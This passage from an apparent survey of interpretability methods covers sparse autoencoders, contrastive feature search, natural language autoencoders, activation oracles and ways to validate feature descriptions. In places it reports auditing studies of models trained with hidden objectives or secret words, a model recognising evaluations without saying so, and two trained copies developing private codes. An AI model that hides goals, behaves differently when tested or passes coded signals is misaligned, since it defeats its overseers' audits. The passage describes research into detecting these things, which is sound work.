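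Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's activations could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this. Their view seems reasonable, since the model could represent the user as female without saying so. Researchers might then find the assumption by comparing the two models' activations on ordinary prompts, as long as it was active there. This is probably the clearest case for looking inside a model during an audit. When a behaviour does appear in the outputs, reading them takes less effort and seems to work about as well. But reading outputs doesn't give the researcher anything to steer the model with, or explain why two behaviours appear together, as the toxic persona did for insecure code and malicious answers.

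#### Searching the training data

Auditors can sometimes look at the training data as well. In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and others trained a model to have a hidden objective for auditors to uncover. SAE-based techniques initially seemed the best tools for this, but Marks later said in an online discussion that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, had proved a good baseline. He took this mostly as a sign that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had thought.

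Like keyword search, this method starts from words the auditor types. But it searches training documents instead of feature labels, so a bad label can't cause the auditor to miss a relevant document. The auditor still needs some idea of what to type, and outsiders rarely have a company's training data. The baseline's success also makes the game weaker evidence for SAEs. Finding the objective with an SAE shows that the SAE can help, but not that the auditor needed it.

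### Are SAEs better for unknown concepts?

AxBench was one of several disappointing results for SAEs in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind described another in a research update. They trained detectors for harmful requests on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on new datasets and new kinds of jailbreak. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect even on the new data. The best single SAE feature did worse. Detectors that used five or more features closed most of the gap but still transferred less well to new data than the probe. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

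Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that such results come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), they distinguish tasks that start with a concept from tasks that end with one. Detecting harmful requests and steering a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge both start with a known concept. Finding out what makes people click on a headline ends with a concept, because the researcher doesn't know the answer in advance. They argue that SAEs are especially useful for the second kind, even if other methods are better for the first.

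Here, a concept counts as "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer to their question. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks. Concepts that people have no word for, such as some of those in AlphaZero, are a much smaller group, and the paper's evidence is not mainly about them.

Peng and colleagues also explain the difference. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a detector trained on the original has an advantage. Prompting has an advantage in steering because language models have already learned to follow instructions, and including a named concept is an easy instruction. Neither advantage helps a researcher who has no concept to detect or ask for. An SAE gives that researcher a long but manageable list of candidates to narrow down to those that predict the outcome.

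A feature's errors also matter less in discovery than in detection. Suppose an SAE feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, but the feature misses a third of such headlines. It would be a poor detector, but a researcher can still test the idea without the feature, by having people or a language model mark every headline about protests and then checking the clicks directly.

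Movva and colleagues' method ranks SAE features by how well they predict an outcome, such as clicks, and has a language model label the best ones. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from topic models or from asking a language model directly, and people rated them as more helpful. Because the method selects features by contrasting examples and labels them afterwards, this result supports finding features from examples rather than searching for them by name. It also shows that whether to use an SAE is a separate question from how to search one.

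#### Simpler methods can discover things too

The most serious objection is that SAEs may have no special advantage at discovery either. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions. Ranking SAE features had thus revealed an unknown concept in Peng and colleagues' sense, but Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the problem without an SAE, given more time. They point out that Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar faults in datasets by reading the texts that an ordinary linear probe scored highest.

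In the discussion of the update, a reply to Marks makes a more general version of the objection, which is that SAEs may be useful for generating hypotheses, but it is unclear whether they are better than methods that need only a model's outputs and no expensive dictionary training. Kempf and colleagues' results support this doubt for comparisons between models, while Movva and colleagues' results are evidence against it for datasets such as headlines.

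The difference in results may also partly reflect how researchers test the methods on each kind of task. With a known concept, they can mark the right answers in advance and count every miss. With unknown concepts, they usually check only the hypotheses a method produces, so a method can look better at discovery simply because most of its failures aren't counted. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a real difference that both methods overlook. They knew about the missed assumption only because someone had planted it.

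Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may also be useful for known concepts, and cite Arad and colleagues as a positive sign. Their distinction between known and unknown concepts is a sensible guide to where to try an SAE first, but it doesn't establish that an SAE will find more than a simpler contrast would.

#### When no examples can separate two concepts

Marks thinks that the focus on unknown concepts is too narrow. He guesses that only about 35% of the value of interpretability comes from discovering problems that nobody anticipated. More of it, in his view, comes from cases where researchers know what worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model might tell people what it believes or what they already believe. If the two agree in all the available data, both explanations predict the same answers, so contrastive examples can't distinguish them.

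Features with readable labels might help here, because a researcher can pick one out by its meaning. Marks and colleagues tried this on a classifier of short biographies that relied partly on gender. They inspected the features, identified those related to gender, and removed their influence, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than they had thought. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, since researchers willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could put that work into creating better examples.

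## How a found concept is described and tested

A contrast produces either a vector or a ranked list of feature numbers. Feature 41,207 may well cause some strange behaviour, but a researcher can't predict from the number alone how the feature will behave on new text, or tell whether the contrast picked up a confound instead. For that, the researcher needs a description and a way to test whether it is right.

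### Reading and relabelling

The obvious first step is to read the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and some that activate it only weakly. For a difference-in-means vector, a researcher can make a similar list by running ordinary text through the model, taking the dot product of the vector with each activation, and sorting the passages by the result. Both ends of the list are worth reading, because the vector points away from set B as well as towards set A.

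A language model can read the passages and write the label, as in ordinary automatic labelling. Many labelling pipelines show the model only text that activates the feature, so the label may describe something just as common in other text. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead give the model ten random passages that activate the feature and ten that don't, and ask what the active ones share. If half of the inactive passages are also polite, "polite text" is not a good label.

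Relabelling takes little work once a contrast has narrowed the list of features. To compare chatbots, the team ran their responses through Llama 3.3 70B and its SAE, relabelled only the 200 features whose frequency differed most, and had a language model turn the new labels into hypotheses. A judge model then checked each hypothesis against the responses. On 1,000 chat prompts, xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models of the time. For example, when a riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking how many had left the basket, Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had never mentioned a basket.

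Jiang and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that occurred together unexpectedly often in 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu 3, an open model. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts occurred with features for "hope" in the responses. The labels alone did little to explain this, but when the team read the examples, they found that many answers to maths problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, and also used it on some coding questions that had several parts and involved a character.

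When the team relabelled the whole dictionary using passages from two collections of text, searches by label worked better on similar text. This suggests relabelling with passages like those in the contrast. But if all the active passages come from set A and all the inactive ones from set B, the labelling model will probably describe the difference between the sets, regardless of what the feature responds to. It is safer to take both active and inactive passages from each set.

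A researcher can also list the tokens that a direction promotes, using the calculation described earlier for output-based labels. This calculation takes almost no time and works on a difference in means as well as on a feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to write a description from a feature's direction alone. This avoids relying on an unrepresentative sample of text, but the researcher has no example passages to check the description against.

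### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that describes activations in whole sentences. It trains two copies of the model being studied. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt in which an activation replaces one token, and writes four or five short snippets about that activation. The second, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It is trained to reproduce the original activation from the description, without the original text.

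If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\hat h(z)$ the rebuilt activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat h(z)\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing this average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

The team first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. The verbalizer then described many activations and received a higher reward when the reconstructor's output was closer to the original activation, while the reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. After this stage, the scores for three Claude models were between 0.6 and 0.8.

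In one investigation, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began to answer, and even before the user's message contained any plausible clue. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets anyone try the method on a Gemma and a Llama model, with a warning that the descriptions can be wrong.

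#### What the score guarantees

A high score means that the descriptions contain enough information for this particular reconstructor to approximate the activations. Some sentences may still be false, and the text may even be unreadable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the training on summaries in early experiments, some verbalizers' text became garbled while their scores rose.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its plot.

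In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from a public verbalizer for a Qwen model, replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The unaltered descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but replacing a claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test missed most cases of a topic that he knew the activation contained. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected the score, while hiding its content words ruined it. The score therefore seems to depend more on the general subject than on the details.

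In a small artificial setting where he knew the correct answers, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which a false statement helped the reconstructor because the two had learned to use it as a signal. An independently trained reconstructor relied much less on the coded statements but still used the true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in the Claude models. Shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

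The descriptions contained many false claims. A description might correctly say that a passage is about Korean historical records and then name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. These checks cover only claims about the text, since nobody has a correct answer to compare with claims about what the model was thinking.

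More training doesn't necessarily help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested verbalizers for Qwen3-8B on several practical tasks, such as revealing when a book was written or how the model was solving a maths problem. Performance on both tasks improved over the first 100 training steps and then declined, although the reconstruction score kept rising. Adding a short final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions much more accurate, but applying the same rewards throughout training made them vague.

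#### Describing a contrast

A verbalizer is trained on ordinary activations, so it may not be able to describe a difference between two of them. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, first tested word arithmetic, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". When the activations came from the words themselves, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected fourth word, depending on the model, and the descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word. This suggests that subtracting an activation changes the verbalizer's description as expected.

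The team then compared activations on neutral prompts between models that had learned to hide a secret word and the original models. The verbalizer's descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the models, but they included "book" for almost every model, whether or not that was the secret. Such descriptions can mislead because the method rescales every vector to the same length before describing it, so a tiny difference that arose by chance can get as fluent a description as a large one. Describing some unrelated differences as well shows which words the verbalizer uses whatever difference it is given.

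The method did less well on models with harmful training. An auditing agent used each method's output to work out what the training had been about, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.67 with the verbalizer, 3.55 with a method that combines promoted tokens with steering, and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The verbalizer had learned to begin with a text's genre and format, so its descriptions opened with phrases like "Blog-style article tone" and mentioned risky finance only in passing. The agent took the repeated genre labels to be the main finding.

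### Asking questions about an activation

Another kind of reader answers a specific question about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about a million examples, each with one or more activations, a question and the correct answer. Some questions were about hidden instructions the model had received, some were yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and others asked for the words just before or after the activation.

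The resulting models, called activation oracles, could answer questions unlike those in their training. When asked for a Gemma model's secret word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. An oracle can also take a difference vector as input. In the audit by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, oracles averaged 3.18, better than the verbalizer.

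A question directs the verbalizer to what the researcher cares about, so the answer is less likely to get lost among remarks about genre. The main weakness of keyword search is that the researcher has to think of the question. A question also makes it easier for the verbalizer to guess. If someone asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, "yes" is a plausible answer whatever the activation contains. An unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could shift their own oracles' scores by about 10%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a further problem: an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. The answer could then be correct without giving the researcher any information about the model that they couldn't get by reading the text.

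#### Using a reader without a contrast

Verbalizers and oracles work on one activation from one conversation, so the researcher doesn't need to sort any examples. This helps with concepts that a contrast would cancel out, such as a model's recognition that every scenario is a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 by describing 50 random tokens from each response. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions referred to a test in more than 5% of responses. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. For comparison, 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions were flagged, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

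Without a contrast, the description can include anything in the activation, such as grammar and topic, and doesn't separate what is unusual from what is always there. Describing every token is also impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens, because a verbalizer generates up to about 500 tokens for each activation. A contrast can show which tokens to describe first.

### New words for concepts

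All these methods describe a concept in ordinary English, which may have no good word for it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people should coin words for such concepts, as they do for other new ideas. The word "doomscrolling", for example, replaces a paragraph of explanation, and people can combine it with other words.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this on Gemma 3 4B. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained only its vector, using 700 questions with an added request for "a [new word] answer". Training made the model more likely to give responses with a particular property, such as flattery, and less likely to give its usual responses. The word therefore got its meaning from contrasting examples, without a definition.

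Next they asked Gemma what the new word meant. To test its answer, they replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's description and measured whether the responses changed in the same way. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples each version closed. A figure above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training examples.

| Property of the responses | New word | Gemma's description | Best one-word synonym |
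|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions usually worked well, but the one for frequent use of "like" lost most of the effect. Single words did much worse. Gemma's first suggested synonym closed only 25% of the gap on average, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a concept by typing one word.

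Some synonyms had the intended effect on the model but made no sense to people as descriptions of the concept. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a one-sentence answer. When the team asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4.

The seven properties in the table all have ordinary names, so these results show that a new word can stand for a concept, but not that a new word was needed. A harder case was a word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma this word together with words for "shorter" and "more numerical", whereas putting examples in the prompt generally failed. People may still have to learn such a concept from examples, as the grandmasters did with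 AlphaZero's chess plans.

### Testing the description

A description written from a set of examples will usually fit those examples, so the first real test is whether it fits others. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use this test in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, which compares the responses of two models. They group related prompts and divide each group in two, keeping all responses to a prompt in the same part so that very similar responses can't end up on both sides. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from one part and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ. A judge then uses the hypothesis to score how well a response from the other part fits each model, without knowing which model wrote it.

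They accept a hypothesis if the judge's scores separate the two models better than chance. Because they test many hypotheses at once, they also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to at most 5% of those accepted.

To check the method, researchers gave one copy of a Gemini model hidden instructions to adopt a persona, and did this for 36 personas. Each run used 35 groups of prompts about other personas. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed. The average AUROC was 0.94 on new prompts from the same group and 0.88 on prompts from other groups. In every run, at least one hypothesis correctly identified the persona.

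However, only about 65% of the groups produced a hypothesis that identified the correct trait. Roughly a third of the hypotheses therefore passed the test while describing something else, usually a related but less specific trait. Their average AUROC was 0.90, not far below the 0.96 for the correct hypotheses. A description that passes can tell the two sets apart, but other descriptions may be able to do so too, including one based on a confound.

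The same test works for a feature's description if a judge uses the description to sort examples that weren't used to choose or label the feature.

#### Steering in both directions

If a direction represents the concept, adding it should produce the behaviour where it was absent, and subtracting it should reduce the behaviour where it was present. A researcher who tries many strengths can easily find one that makes the direction look more effective than it is. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes a stricter design that fixes the direction, layer, token position and strength before testing, and compares the result with those from random vectors of the same length.

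Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 with vectors made by contrasting prompts that announced a test with matched prompts that didn't. On all six evaluations, the verbalizer mentioned tests more often when they added the vectors and less often when they subtracted them. Šekrst and Geld reply that a direction for artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would probably have done the same.

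A more specific test is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, and changed the related words to match. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. In another experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit didn't contain the answer, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the edited vector may act like an extra instruction. In that case, the result would not prove that the original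 activation contained a belief about rewards.

#### Looking for counterexamples

The last test is to look for cases where the description fails, either by inserting suspicious tokens into unrelated text or by editing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes as the description predicts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the prompt edits with an agent that runs 5 to 15 such experiments for each unexpected behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the output range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

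The team then tested whether activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or labelled SAE features could help another agent predict the results of these edits. The agent predicted no better with any of them than it did from reading the conversation alone. The descriptions often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated that one led to the other in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit had changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tool have helped auditors find secrets that researchers had trained into a model, but this result is a good reason to treat a description as a hypothesis and to run the experiment whenever possible.

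### Using contrast and search together

Contrast and keyword search can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Suppose a researcher wants to know why an assistant sometimes abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Contrast.** Collect conversations in which the assistant backed down and others in which it held its ground, and set half of the questions aside. Rank the features on the remaining half and calculate the difference in means.
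2. **Describe.** Relabel the top features from active and inactive passages, and have a verbalizer describe the difference. Suppose the main descriptions are "apologising for a mistake" and "deferring to an expert".
3. **Search.** Look for both phrases, and others with similar meanings, among the labels of the whole dictionary. This may find features that the contrast ranked too low, for instance because the dictionary splits deference into several narrow features. Then measure how active each of them is on the original examples.
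4. **Refine.** Add conversations in which the assistant apologises but keeps its answer, and others in which the user claims no expertise but the assistant still backs down. Check that the two sets don't also differ in length, syntax or answer format, which *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists among the common faults of contrasts. Then rank the features again.

If the apology feature drops down the new ranking and the deference feature stays near the top, apologies were probably a confound. The researcher can repeat the last three steps until the list is stable, and only then use the conversations they set aside. After that, they can try steering and search for counterexamples.

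The method is weakest when the researcher moves from describing a feature to searching with that description, because the search depends on words again. Suppose the "deference" feature really responds to long, formal messages, and experts in the examples happened to write that way. A search for "deference" would return features unrelated to the original and miss any with labels about formality. The researcher might then add more conversations with experts, who also write formally, and the refined contrast would seem to support the wrong description. Agreement between the new description and an old label is also weak evidence, since language models wrote both and may have made the same error.

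It helps to keep the feature's number and example passages next to its name, and to look for related features by comparing directions as well as labels. The researcher should also test the returned features on the original conversations before changing the contrast. In this example, the quickest check would be to test the "deference" feature on a few short, casual messages from experts. If it is inactive even when the assistant backs down, the name is wrong, and the researcher can go back to the feature itself without repeating the search.
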